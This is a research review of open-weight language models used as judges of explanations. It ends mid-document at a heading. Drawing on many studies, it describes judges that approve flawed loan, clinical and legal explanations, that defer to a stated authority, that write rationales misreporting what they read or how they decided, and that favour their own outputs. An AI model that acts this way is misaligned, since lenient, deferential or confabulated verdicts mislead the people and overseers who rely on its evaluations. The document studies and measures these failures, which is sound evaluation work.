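# Sycophancy, confabulation and incoherence in open-weight language models that judge explanations

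## How language models judge explanations, and three ways they fail

In research on language models, a judge is a model that scores or compares texts written by other models or by people. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers and companies now use judges for much of this grading. Many of the graded texts are explanations, which give reasons for an answer, a prediction or a decision. For instance, *XAI-Arena* (2026) uses judges on explanations of machine-learning predictions, and *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses them on explanations of why a rule system denied someone's request.

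A judge often writes reasons for its scores. The research literature tends to call these reasons "explanations" too. To avoid confusion, "explanation" here always means the text being judged, and "rationale" means the judge's reasons.

Language models that judge text fail in several ways, and three matter most when the text is an explanation. A judge can give high scores to nearly everything or change its scores under pressure (sycophancy), invent claims about what it read or how it decided (confabulation), or contradict itself (incoherence). Most studies measure only one or two of these failures, and there is no good reason yet to treat them as a single problem.

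### From prompt to score

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adopts a formal description of judging as a function. The function takes the item to judge, the criteria, the type of evaluation and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a score, label or ranking, sometimes with reasons and suggestions for improvement.

In practice, the researcher implements the function with a prompt containing the question, the explanation that answers it and a rubric, which is a set of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. The prompt may also assign the judge a role and prescribe an output format. The judge generates a reply, and a short program extracts the scores.

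Arunkumar V's prompt contains the facts of the case, the policy, the decision, anything about the request that the person cannot change, and the explanation. The judge must return three whole numbers from 1 to 5, rating whether the explanation's reasons are true under the policy, whether changing exactly the facts it names would reverse the denial, and how good the explanation is overall.

*AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a study of models for mobile-network security, uses Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, as its judge. The model receives a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer and a rubric, and returns four scores between 0 and 1 followed by a short rationale. The designers wanted to keep the rationale from influencing the scores. But because the model writes the rationale after the scores, the rationale cannot have produced them, even if it reads like an account of how the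 judge reached them.

Both of these judges score one text at a time, which researchers call pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two texts. A pairwise judge that must choose cannot approve everything, but its winner may be the less bad of two flawed explanations. Anyone who needs to know whether a particular explanation is fit to send out therefore needs a pointwise score, which is unreliable if the judge approves explanations indiscriminately.

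A reference answer makes the judge's task easier, because the judge can compare two texts instead of working out the truth alone. But companies often lack complete correct answers for their own customers' data, so *From Text to Voice* (2026), which evaluates models that operate software tools, tests judging without references. Arunkumar V's prompt has no reference explanation either, but it does contain the full policy and facts, from which a careful reader could derive the right verdict.

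### Why people choose open-weight judges

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run locally. One attraction is privacy, and *From Text to Voice* recommends open judges to organisations that cannot send customer data to an outside provider. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, argues that sending data abroad to check legal compliance may itself conflict with the rules being checked. Dussert ran four small judges on a single laptop.

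Cost matters too, since a study may need a verdict on every output of every model it tests. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses the open-weight Qwen3-32B for this reason, after finding that its scores correlated strongly with those of a proprietary model and a larger open one. The correlation is evidence that the cheaper judge can replace a more expensive one, but weaker evidence that either judges correctly.

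Researchers can also keep an open-weight model at a fixed version. A provider can update a proprietary model without notice, and after that nobody can repeat the original study. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) avoids this problem by using only downloadable models. Even with fixed parameters, the scores depend on the prompt and the sampling settings, so Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, ask researchers to report these along with the model's version.

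### An invented example: the loan denial

The following case is invented. A lender rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and also anyone whose credit history is shorter than 24 months. An applicant has debt payments of 46% and a history of 14 months, so each rule is enough for a denial on its own. A language model writes this explanation:

> We declined your application because your credit history is only 14 months long. Once it reaches 24 months, you will qualify.

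The first sentence is true. The second is false, because the debt payments would still be over the limit. (Real models make this mistake. In one of Arunkumar V's cases, Gemma-4-12B correctly told a family that its assets were too high for public housing, but left out that owning a suitable home also barred it.)

The judge receives the policy, the facts, the explanation and a rubric with three criteria. The prompt also mentions that a senior underwriter has approved the explanation. The judge returns these scores:

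| Criterion | Question in the rubric | Judge's score (1–5) | Defensible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is every statement true under the policy? | 5 | 2 |
| Completeness | Does the explanation give every ground for the denial? | 5 | 2 |
| Usefulness | Would following the advice lead to approval? | 2 | 1 |

Its rationale reads:

> The explanation is accurate and thorough. It cites the 14-month credit history and gives a phone number for appeals. It does not mention the debt limit, so the applicant could be denied again. I based these scores only on the policy and the facts.

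### Sycophancy: unconditional praise and deference

The two 5s are far too generous. The average score is 4, which many lenders would presumably count as a pass. But one generous verdict could be an isolated mistake. To test for unconditional praise, where the model gives high scores whatever the quality of the text, the lender would have to submit good, poor and nonsensical explanations of the same denial and see whether they all score well.

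Deference is a change of verdict caused by someone's stated view, status or insistence. Detecting it takes a different experiment, in which we delete only the line about the senior underwriter and run the judge again. If the correctness score falls from 5 to 3, the underwriter's approval had raised it by two points. The two behaviours can occur separately. A harsh judge may still defer to authority, and a judge that already gives everything a 5 can't raise its scores under pressure.

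"Sycophancy" fits deference better than it fits unconditional praise. Dictionaries define the word as insincere flattery, usually of the powerful and for gain, and a judge grading a third party's text often has nobody to flatter. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to pass bad work "agreeableness bias" instead. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a psychometric study, gives the broader usage some support. It started from nine possible facets of sycophancy and listed "uncritical evaluation" and "deference to authority" separately.

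Work on chat assistants makes a similar distinction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim even though it would otherwise answer differently, from sycophantic praise, where it compliments the user directly. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also counts praise of the user's work, and finds that most excessive praise is for the work. *Jagged Judges* (2026) points out that most of the sycophancy literature studies models as assistants. Whether a given result carries over to judges has to be tested, because a model that flatters its users might not be a lenient grader.

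### Confabulation: about the text and about the judge

Confabulation is a false claim in the rationale about the judged text or about how the judge reached its verdict. In the loan example, the rationale mentions a phone number, but anyone who reads the explanation can see that it contains none. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, calls this "evaluation hallucination" and reports that judges misdescribe responses, fabricate flaws and alter the task. Judges can confabulate flaws as well as merits, and both matter equally.

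The rationale's last sentence is harder to check, because rereading the explanation can't show whether the judge based its scores "only on the policy and the facts". If deleting the underwriter's approval changes the score, that claim is false. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for systematically producing plausible rationales that cite features which did not cause the decision, even though every statement about the text in such a rationale may be true.

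Since nobody can observe all the causes of a verdict directly, Tapwal and colleagues test for what they call cue invariance. They hold the texts fixed and change only an irrelevant cue, such as a label naming a summary's source. Write X for the evidence in the texts, C for the cue and r for the judge's ranking. A cue-invariant judge satisfies

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X),

so that knowing the cue does not help to predict the ranking. They require the same stability of measurable properties of the rationale. This is a practical substitute for faithfulness and not quite the same thing. A judge that fails the test responds to something it should ignore, but a judge that passes could still misreport which parts of the text moved it.

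### Incoherence: between criteria and between rationale and score

Incoherence means that a judge's outputs on one item contradict each other. In the loan example, the scores are contradictory because a correctness score of 5 implies that the applicant will qualify after 24 months, while a usefulness score of 2 implies that following this advice would probably fail. Scores on different criteria can differ without contradiction, since an explanation can be clear but false. They contradict each other only when the rubric's definitions link the two criteria.

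The other form of incoherence is a mismatch between rationale and score. For example, the rationale notes that the debt limit is missing, but the judge still gives completeness a 5. Dussert describes this pattern in small judges of legal compliance, where the written reason identifies a violation but the verdict field reads "true", meaning compliant. The pattern also occurs in larger proprietary models. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge in one test because its reasoning and score were frequently inconsistent.

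Incoherence can be detected without knowing the right answer. Dussert's definition counts a case whenever the verdict is "compliant" and the reason contains a negative expression such as "does not", "lacks" or "no". This rule is easy to apply but crude, because it would also count a reason like "there is no violation". A coherent judgment can also be wrong. If a judge gave the loan explanation three 5s and a glowing rationale, the scores and rationale would agree but be further from the truth.

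### Measuring a judge against the truth

Suppose a judge passes all of 100 explanations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. It catches none of the flawed ones, yet its accuracy is 80%, which sounds respectable.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judge passes 100% of explanations and 80% of them are sound, so chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.80 + 0.00 × 0.20 = 0.80. Observed agreement is also 0.80, so kappa is 0.

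The false approval rate is the share of flawed texts that the judge passes. Here it is 20 out of 20, or 100%.

AUROC is the chance that the judge scores a random sound text above a random flawed one, counting ties as half. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one sound and one flawed text. If the judge gives every text a "pass", every pair is a tie, and AUROC is 800 / 1,600 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

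Now compare a judge that fails 12 of the 20 flawed explanations but also wrongly fails 12 of the 80 sound ones:

| Measure | Passes everything | Catches 12 of 20 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.42 |
| False approval rate | 100% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.73 |

Raw agreement cannot tell a useless judge from a moderately useful one.

This happens with real judges. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty programs. People had labeled about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid would agree with the human labels about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would agree about 92.5% of the time.

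False approval also distorts the judge's measurements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 40% of a model's answers are right, this judge will on average report that 54% are.

None of these measures is enough alone. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that gives every sound explanation a 5 and every flawed one a 4 has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though its false approval rate is 100% with a pass mark of 4. Raising the pass mark to 5 would fix this judge, but no pass mark would fix one whose scores are unrelated to quality. Kappa depends on how common flaws are. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object in *Balanced Accuracy* that it can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even for a judge that handles the rare class well. They prefer the average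 of the share of sound texts passed and the share of flawed texts caught. For a judge that only passes or fails, this average equals the AUROC.

Results also depend on how "flawed" is defined. Arunkumar V used the proprietary GPT-6 Luna as a judge to try to identify explanations that would leave a person denied again. Its scores for whether acting on the explanation would work had an AUROC of 0.97. Its scores for whether the explanation's reasons were true had an AUROC of 0.62, because a true reason can still be useless to the person.

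### The same score again, or the right score

Reliability is whether a judge gives the same score again, and validity is whether it gives the right one. Dussert calls a judge that marks every response compliant "perfectly reliable and entirely invalid". Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues write that random error harms reliability, while systematic error harms validity.

Researchers can test a judge's reliability without knowing the correct verdict. Dev and colleagues submit the same item repeatedly, change its layout or paraphrase it, and check that the score stays the same. They also rewrite responses so that the correct verdict flips, and check that the judge's verdict flips too. A judge that approves every response would fail this second test. Dev and colleagues also call it a reliability test, but it measures validity in the sense used here.

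Testing a judge's validity requires an outside standard, usually human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found with two small open-weight models that a judge can be consistent but wrong by that standard. But human ratings also have problems. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues describe studies with vague instructions and criteria whose definitions change from paper to paper, so a low correlation with human scores does not always show whether the judge or the human raters were wrong. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by deliberately planting flaws in explanations, because they then know where the flaws are.

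## Tests on explanations whose quality is known

Some tests use explanations that an expert has already graded or that a program can check against exact rules, so researchers don't need to plant flaws. They give the same explanations to a judge and compare its scores with the expert's grades or the program's results.

None of the studies described here tests the same open-weight judges for all three of sycophancy, confabulation and incoherence, so they don't show whether these failures occur together. They analyse scores much more than rationales, so most of their evidence concerns unconditional praise.

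### Denied requests checked against exact rules

In the loan example, the applicant broke two rules, so following the explanation's advice would have led to a second denial. Arunkumar V studies this failure on a large scale, calling an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites could turn the denial into an approval of the same request. A student who is denied one grant, for example, can't fix that denial by applying for a different grant.

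The rules alone determine whether an explanation meets this standard. A "reason" here is a set of facts that forces a denial by itself, but would not if any fact were removed from the set. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when the changeable facts it cites include at least one from every reason. If they include none from some reason, that reason still forces a denial however the person changes the cited facts. If they include at least one from every reason, the remaining facts do not contain a complete reason, so some change to the cited facts must avoid the denial.

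The loan applicant was rejected for two reasons, high debt payments and a short credit history. These share no fact, so an explanation that cites only one of them can't be recourse-valid. Suppose instead that the lender rejected people with high debt payments and no guarantor, and also people with a short credit history and no guarantor. Finding a guarantor would then fix both problems, so an explanation that cited either reason in full would be recourse-valid.

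Arunkumar V turned seven sets of real rules into programs. Three cover eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four cover access to documents, code repositories and computing clusters. Twenty language models wrote explanations of denials under these rules. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and the program worked out whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. In six of the seven rule sets, when a denial has several reasons, citing one correct reason is almost never enough to pass this test. The listing step can introduce errors, but a hand check of 200 explanations gave the same verdict for 95% of them.

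Three judges, all 2026 models, then each rated 2,800 explanations of denials from the multiple-reason part of the benchmark. They returned scores without rationales. Each AUROC in the table measures how well a rating separated the recourse-valid explanations from the rest.

| Judge | Gave 4 or 5 for "reasons are true" | AUROC, "reasons are true" | AUROC, "acting on it would work" | AUROC, overall quality |
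|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (proprietary) | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges seem to approve nearly everything when asked about truth. Their high pass rate alone doesn't show how well they judge, because most of these explanations do cite a true reason. The share that does averages about 87% across the twenty writers, so a perfect judge of truth would also pass about that many.

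The AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62 don't show that the judges are bad at recognising truth either. Arunkumar V's program can check exactly whether an explanation cites a rule that applied, but this check predicts recourse with an AUROC of only 0.49, which is no better than guessing. We therefore can't predict whether an explanation will help by checking whether its reasons are true.

The judges passed about the right number of explanations, but their ratings were only slightly better than chance at separating explanations that cite a true reason from those that don't (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). Some of their disagreement with the program may come from different standards, since the program gives credit for a single true reason even if the explanation adds irrelevant facts, while the judges had to rate all the reasons together. But Arunkumar V cites a similar result from another 2026 benchmark, RGDT-Bench,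 in which judges did about as well as chance at spotting incomplete justifications of rule-based decisions.

The question about outcomes worked far better. Gemma-4-31B had an AUROC of 0.92, close to the proprietary judge's 0.97. Qwen3.8-27B is nearly as large but scored 0.67. Its considered answer appears to have been less informative than a count of the facts an explanation cites, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 on the larger collection from which the judges' sample came. The count is informative because a longer list is more likely to touch on every reason.

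Qwen was also the weakest of the three at writing these explanations. When denials had several reasons, 77% of its explanations were recourse-valid, compared with 92% for Luna and 97% for Gemma. Perhaps a model has to be able to work through the rules itself before it can judge another model's account of them, but three judges are too few to establish this. When Arunkumar V left out each judge's own explanations, no AUROC moved by more than 0.005, so the judges' favouritism towards their own writing does not explain the results.

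All three questions were in a single prompt, so answering one could have affected the next. To test this, Arunkumar V asked GPT-6 Luna one question per call about 700 explanations that it had already rated. The outcome question did just as well alone (0.97, against 0.96 for the same explanations in the joint prompt), but the quality question fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Part of the quality rating's accuracy had therefore come from the question before it, and someone who copied only the "overall quality" question from this rubric would get a less accurate judge than the table suggests. Arunkumar V ran this test only on Luna, so the size of the effect in the two open-weight judges is unknown.

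Even a judge with a high AUROC on this test could approve bad advice. An explanation counts as recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't propose that change. Arunkumar V had three smaller open-weight models tell people exactly what to change, then checked the models' advice against the rules. When the explanation was recourse-valid, the advice as written worked only 59% to 64% of the time.

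### Failed clinical reasoning

No program can check a diagnosis in this way, so *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) relied on two licensed physicians and two senior clinical interns. The study used five versions of each of 40 published cases with rare diagnoses, from the full case to one with most of the telling clues removed. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, wrote out their reasoning and a final diagnosis for all 200 versions. The experts scored these outputs from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including diagnostic accuracy, reasoning about alternative diagnoses, and communication.

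Ajmal and colleagues then collected 142 failures, which the experts had scored at 0.25 or below, and gave them to four judges. Each judge received the full case, the rubric, the complete output and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval. (Two of the judges returned a few unusable replies, which is why the totals differ.)

| Judge | Failures approved | False approval rate | Best possible average |
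|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (open-weight, medical) | 138 of 138 | 100% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (open-weight) | 126 of 142 | 88.7% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (open-weight, trained to reason) | 80 of 141 | 56.7% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini (proprietary) | 68 of 142 | 47.9% | 76% |

A false approval rate alone doesn't show whether a judge can distinguish good explanations from bad ones, but it does limit how well the judge can do. The last column averages the share of failures each judge caught with 100%, as if the judge had approved every sound explanation. Collot and colleagues recommend averaging these two rates, and guessing would give 50%. Llama-3.1-8B would reach at most 56%.

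A higher pass mark might improve Llama's result. Ajmal and colleagues describe its scores as compressed into a narrow passing range, but Llama might still score sound outputs slightly higher than failures. HuatuoGPT often gives the maximum score, and outputs with that score would pass however high the mark was set.

These judges were given the correct answer. In one case it was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but HuatuoGPT diagnosed duodenal atresia, a blockage further along, in the small intestine. The experts scored this diagnosis 0, while automated judges scored it 1.

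How strict a judge was depended heavily on the criterion. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of failures in reasoning about alternative diagnoses, probably because it could compare the final diagnosis with the reference, which contained nothing about the alternatives a doctor should have considered. Llama-3.1-8B had the same reference but still approved 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses, so providing a reference doesn't ensure that a judge uses it properly. The DeepSeek model was the strictest judge of reasoning, approving 33.3% of failures, yet it approved every failure in communication. An overall approval rate can therefore hide a criterion on which the judge misses almost every failure.

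Ajmal and colleagues attribute the false approvals mainly to fluent writing. Their experts did find that outputs could stay fluent as accuracy fell. When most of the clues were missing, GPT-4o-mini's outputs still averaged 0.88 for communication, while diagnostic accuracy scores fell to 0.45. But this doesn't prove that fluency caused the approvals. The judge may instead have searched the whole output for the correct diagnosis and given credit for finding it. In 69% of GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic failures and 44% of HuatuoGPT's, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the reasoning, even though the final answer was wrong. If so, a prompt that made clearer which part of the text to grade might prevent the mistake.

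The study also reports that both writers favoured their own outputs. HuatuoGPT scored its own outputs 0.096 higher than other judges did, and GPT-4o-mini scored its own 0.051 higher. But HuatuoGPT approved every failure it validly scored, whichever model had written it. A judge this lenient will score its own outputs higher than other judges do even if it doesn't favour them. A test of self-preference would have to check whether HuatuoGPT's scores exceed other judges' scores by more on its own outputs than on GPT-4o-mini's.

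All three open-weight judges have eight billion parameters, so size can't explain why one approved 57% of failures and another 100%. All four judges came out in 2024 or early 2025, well before the study appeared in 2026, and are far weaker than the judges in Arunkumar V's experiment. Their false approval rates are good evidence about small models of that generation, which many people still run locally, but a poor guide to how a current 30-billion-parameter model would do.

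### Software failures: when nearly everything is good

*CLExEval* gave its judges only failures, whereas *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) ended up with almost none. Twelve people, mostly graduate students in computer science, marked 24 explanations of why a program had failed a test. GPT-5-mini wrote all 24. The participants saw a short description of the real cause and gave each explanation a pass or fail on four criteria. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 and the proprietary GPT-5-mini and Grok-4.1-fast judged the same explanations. All three models date from the second half of 2025.

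Porbeck and colleagues conclude that judges are a reliable substitute for people on every criterion except brevity. Here are the figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, alongside two comparisons calculated from the published results:

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by DeepSeek | DeepSeek's agreement with people | Agreement if a judge passed everything | Best possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
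| Identifies the problem | 91% | 94% | 88% | 91% | 91% |
| Explains it clearly | 78% | 94% | 75% | 78% | 78% |
| Tells a developer what to do | 90% | 97% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 88% | 57% | 58% | 67% |

DeepSeek's agreement was 88%, but a judge could have reached 90% or 91% by passing every explanation without reading it. This doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek judged badly. The last column shows the best possible agreement, which a judge would reach by always siding with the majority of the 12 participants. On three of the criteria, that judge would also pass everything, because at least half of the participants passed each explanation. The set contained no explanation that most participants failed on these criteria, so it can't show whether a judge would have caught one.

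Brevity is different because people gave a failing mark 42% of the time, and a judge that followed the majority would have passed some explanations and failed others. DeepSeek passed 88% and Grok 99%, and none of the three judges agreed with people noticeably more often than a judge that passed everything would have. This is real leniency, but people's marks are a somewhat unreliable standard here, since the participants rated brevity the hardest criterion to mark and weren't unanimous about any of the 24 explanations.

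The judges were sometimes stricter than people. GPT-5-mini found that 87% of explanations identified the problem, while people found that 91% did. It was the strictest of the three judges on every criterion, even though it had written the explanations itself.

Porbeck and colleagues have better evidence for their judges from a larger experiment. Each model wrote explanations, scored them, and then used them to repair the faulty program. The score ran from 0 to 6 and combined the four judged criteria with two that a program computed. A repair counted as successful if the program passed the test it had failed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 worked with combinations of three kinds of debugging information, 89% of repairs succeeded with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations and 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter. Without any explanation, 50% succeeded.

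Easy bugs could account for part of this gap, since they probably lead to both better explanations and better repairs. Two of the six points also came from the program rather than the judge. But Porbeck and colleagues report that the connection with successful repairs was strongest for the three judged criteria other than brevity, and a judge that passed everything could not have produced that connection. DeepSeek's scores were apparently informative when explanations varied widely in quality, which the 24 explanations in the human study did not.

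### Court cases: when most explanations are bad

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested language-model judges on much worse material. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two automatic methods to extract the passages behind each prediction as its explanation. Many of these passages are barely readable, and one consists of the words "the city . 6 . on an". A legal expert decided whether the passages for each case supported the outcome and whether they were sufficient to reach it. The passages failed on both counts in nine of ten cases with one extraction method and in seven of ten with the other. A second expert picked out passages by hand for the same ten cases, bringing the total to 30 sets.

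Three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 judged the same sets. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient at a kappa of 0.40, Mixtral-8x7B at 0.22 and Gemma-2-27B at −0.03, which is slightly worse than chance. But the 95% confidence interval for Llama runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so the sample is too small to tell whether Llama's agreement was negligible or substantial.

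Namazov and colleagues also included examples of the expert's verdicts in the prompt, which raised Gemma's kappa on sufficiency to 0.20 and lowered Llama's to 0.30. When they rewrote the expert's comments in a more polished style, kappa for the question about support fell for all three judges, for example from 0.13 to 0.03 for Mixtral. With only 30 sets, these shifts could be noise. They still suggest caution about any single kappa from a small study, because kappa changed when the comments were reworded, even though the expert's verdicts stayed the same.

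Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A judge that approved the broken snippets could get the same low kappa as one that rejected the expert's hand-picked passages. So this study is evidence that older open-weight models are unreliable judges of legal explanations, but only weak evidence that they are too generous.

### Explanations of machine-learning predictions

*XAI-Arena* used a proprietary judge (GPT-5.4, in April 2026), but the study is a useful comparison because its judge clearly did not praise everything. The judge rated explanations of predictions such as whether a customer would leave a phone company. Some explanations came from SHAP and LIME, which listed the inputs that pushed a prediction up or down, and others came from DiCE, which listed changes to the inputs that would reverse the prediction. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judge's average ratings ranged from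 5.70 for clarity to 2.89 for how well an explanation supports a decision.

The researchers also had 48 people rate explanations of one customer's case. Four of these explanations were text only, and each was rated on eight criteria, giving 32 pairs of average human and model ratings. The rank correlation between them was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The model's ratings were on average 0.26 points higher than the human ratings, a small difference on a seven-point scale.

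This is one of the better results for a judge, but the 32 pairs could correlate even if the judge couldn't tell one explanation from another. That would happen if people and the judge both thought that all four explanations were clearer than they were useful. Looking at each criterion separately avoids this problem, and those correlations range from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for supporting a decision. Each is based on only four explanations, so they are very weak evidence, and *XAI-Arena* itself treats them as exploratory.

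*XAI-Arena* also checked the judge's ratings of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation reflects the way the predictive model works. If an explanation names the right inputs as important, removing them should change the prediction a lot. For SHAP and LIME explanations, the judge's ratings had almost no relationship with the size of this change (a rank correlation of −0.13, although it should be positive if the ratings track faithfulness). The ratings correlated strongly, at up to 0.75, with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the data. *XAI-Arena* acknowledges that the difference between the two methods may account for some of this correlation, because SHAP tends to be more stable than LIME and the judge rated it as more faithful.

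The judge could not run the predictive model. It saw the explanation, a description of the task, some of the inputs, the type of model and the name of the explanation method. Its faithfulness ratings depended overwhelmingly on the method, with SHAP averaging 2.2 points above LIME. It also rated explanations of logistic regression, a simple and well-understood model, as more faithful than explanations of neural networks. The judge may have rated the reputation of the methods and models more than the particular explanations. Researchers could test this by swapping the labels and checking whether the ratings change to match. Until then, a faithfulness score from a judge that can't check the underlying model deserves little trust, however closely the judge's clarity scores match people's.

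### Ranking models is easier than judging one explanation

Judges are better at comparing the writers of explanations than at comparing individual texts. Arunkumar V averaged each judge's outcome ratings for each of the twenty writers. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B put the writers in almost the same order as the exact rules did, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. Averaging cancels out many of a judge's random mistakes, but it can't remove a bias that consistently favours one writer.

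*Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) illustrates both points. Its researchers collected 9,000 explanations of 1,000 clips, written by eight models and by people. A proprietary judge and the open-weight Qwen3-Omni-30B, a 2025 model, graded every explanation. Neither judge's grades are ground truth, but the human explanations offer a partial check, since we'd expect people to understand the clips better than the models do. Both judges scored people above the best model, the open judge by 1.67 points out of 12 and the stricter proprietary judge by 2.64.

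The two judges' rankings of most writers differed by at most two positions. The exception was the model MiniCPM-o-2.6, which the open judge ranked fourth of nine and the proprietary judge ranked last. Length may have contributed to differences like this. The open judge's scores rose slightly with explanation length (a rank correlation of 0.14), while the proprietary judge's fell slightly (−0.16). The study recommends the open judge for reproducing the study's overall conclusions, but advises treating that judge's scores for individual explanations as only indicative.

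## Open-weight and proprietary judges compared on other texts

Most of the judges that did badly in the previous tests had open weights, but most were also small or a year or two old. Studies that run several models on the same items can help show whether open weights, size or age matters. Few of these studies use explanations, and most use chat messages, answers to general questions, essays or translations into formal logic, so their results may not carry over fully to judges of explanations.

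### Seven open-weight judges of mental-health conversations

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, studied judges that grade the psychological safety of chatbots. They used 3,000 messages that three proprietary chatbots wrote in 20 scripted conversations. The conversations move from friendly talk towards a crisis, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot or a request for risky advice. The judge reports whether the user is in crisis and scores each message from 0 to 5 on six criteria, including empathy, crisis handling, safe advice and healthy boundaries. A message fails if it scores below a set threshold on any criterion. The rubric limits the empathy score to 3 for messages that are warm but hollow, so a judge that rewards flattery breaks an explicit instruction.

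Six of the seven open-weight models tested were unusable as judges. Three often produced output that a program could not read. The prompt asked for written reasoning followed by scores in a fixed format, and llama3.1-8b produced this for only 22% of items, mistral-nemo for 47% and gemma2-9b for 56%. The other three produced readable output but scored nearly everything 4 or 5. qwen3-14b caught 2% of failures, and qwen3-8b and phi4 caught none.

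Unreadable output is weak evidence about a model's judgment, since the model might have given sensible scores in a simpler format. The three lenient models are a clearer case of unconditional praise. In one conversation, the chatbot encouraged the user to depend on it by inviting them to talk at any time. Three proprietary judges scored this 0 or 1 for boundaries, and qwen3-14b scored it 5.

When qwen3-14b judged all 3,000 messages, it failed 0.5% of them, while the average of the three proprietary judges failed 14.9%. Of the messages that this average failed, qwen3-14b also failed 1.8%. The proprietary judges make mistakes too, but a judge that fails one message in 200 is plainly not much use for finding unsafe ones.

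The exception was Gemma-4-26B. It produced readable output, gave 1s and 2s to messages that violated boundaries, and ranked messages in much the same order as the proprietary average (a rank correlation of 0.82 on a smaller sample). But although it failed 16.8% of the messages in that sample, it caught only 31% of the messages that the proprietary average failed. If the average failed about 15% of the sample, as it did of the full set, it also failed only around a quarter of the messages that Gemma failed.

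### Proprietary judges of the same conversations

The three proprietary judges differed greatly from one another.

| Judge | Average overall score (0–5) | Failed on crisis handling | Failed on boundaries | Failed on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.67 | 30.8% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.05 | 26.7% | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.56 | 9.7% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

Gemini was by far the most lenient judge. In one conversation, a user had the means of self-harm at hand. The chatbot replied warmly but offered no emergency resources and did not involve the user's parent, who was present. Gemini scored the reply 5 for both empathy and crisis handling.

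Keeman and Keeman also compared the judges with a psychologist, who rated 173 of the messages. The proprietary judges differed in strictness. Gemini's scores for crisis handling averaged 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's, though this is based on only about 11 messages. Claude and GPT-5.4-mini were stricter than the psychologist on crisis handling, advice and boundaries.

All three judges had trouble scoring empathy, the criterion on which they agreed least with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In their largest disagreements with the psychologist, they gave 4s and 5s to warm but hollow messages that the psychologist scored 1 or 2. Keeman and Keeman attribute this to training that rewards models for warmth. But Claude's empathy scores averaged 0.25 points lower than the psychologist's, so Claude overrated certain messages without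 scoring too high overall. The psychologist's scores are also one person's opinion, and that person helped design the rubric.

The judges agreed much more on whether a user was in crisis at all (alpha 0.80). Similarly, judges of denial explanations did better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work than when asked whether its reasons were true. Perhaps judges do better with concrete questions, though neither study set out to test this.

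Keeman and Keeman report that Gemini favours messages written by its own model family, because it scored them 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. Much of this gap is general leniency, since the published averages imply that Gemini also scored the other companies' messages about 0.56 points higher. That leaves roughly 0.4 points specific to its own family. Keeman and Keeman describe Claude as mildly self-critical. It scored its own family's messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, but the same calculation implies that it scored everyone else's about 0.9 points lower. The smaller gap for its own family could be favouritism, or Claude's messages may have been good enough that the judges had little to disagree about.

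### Disposition or capability
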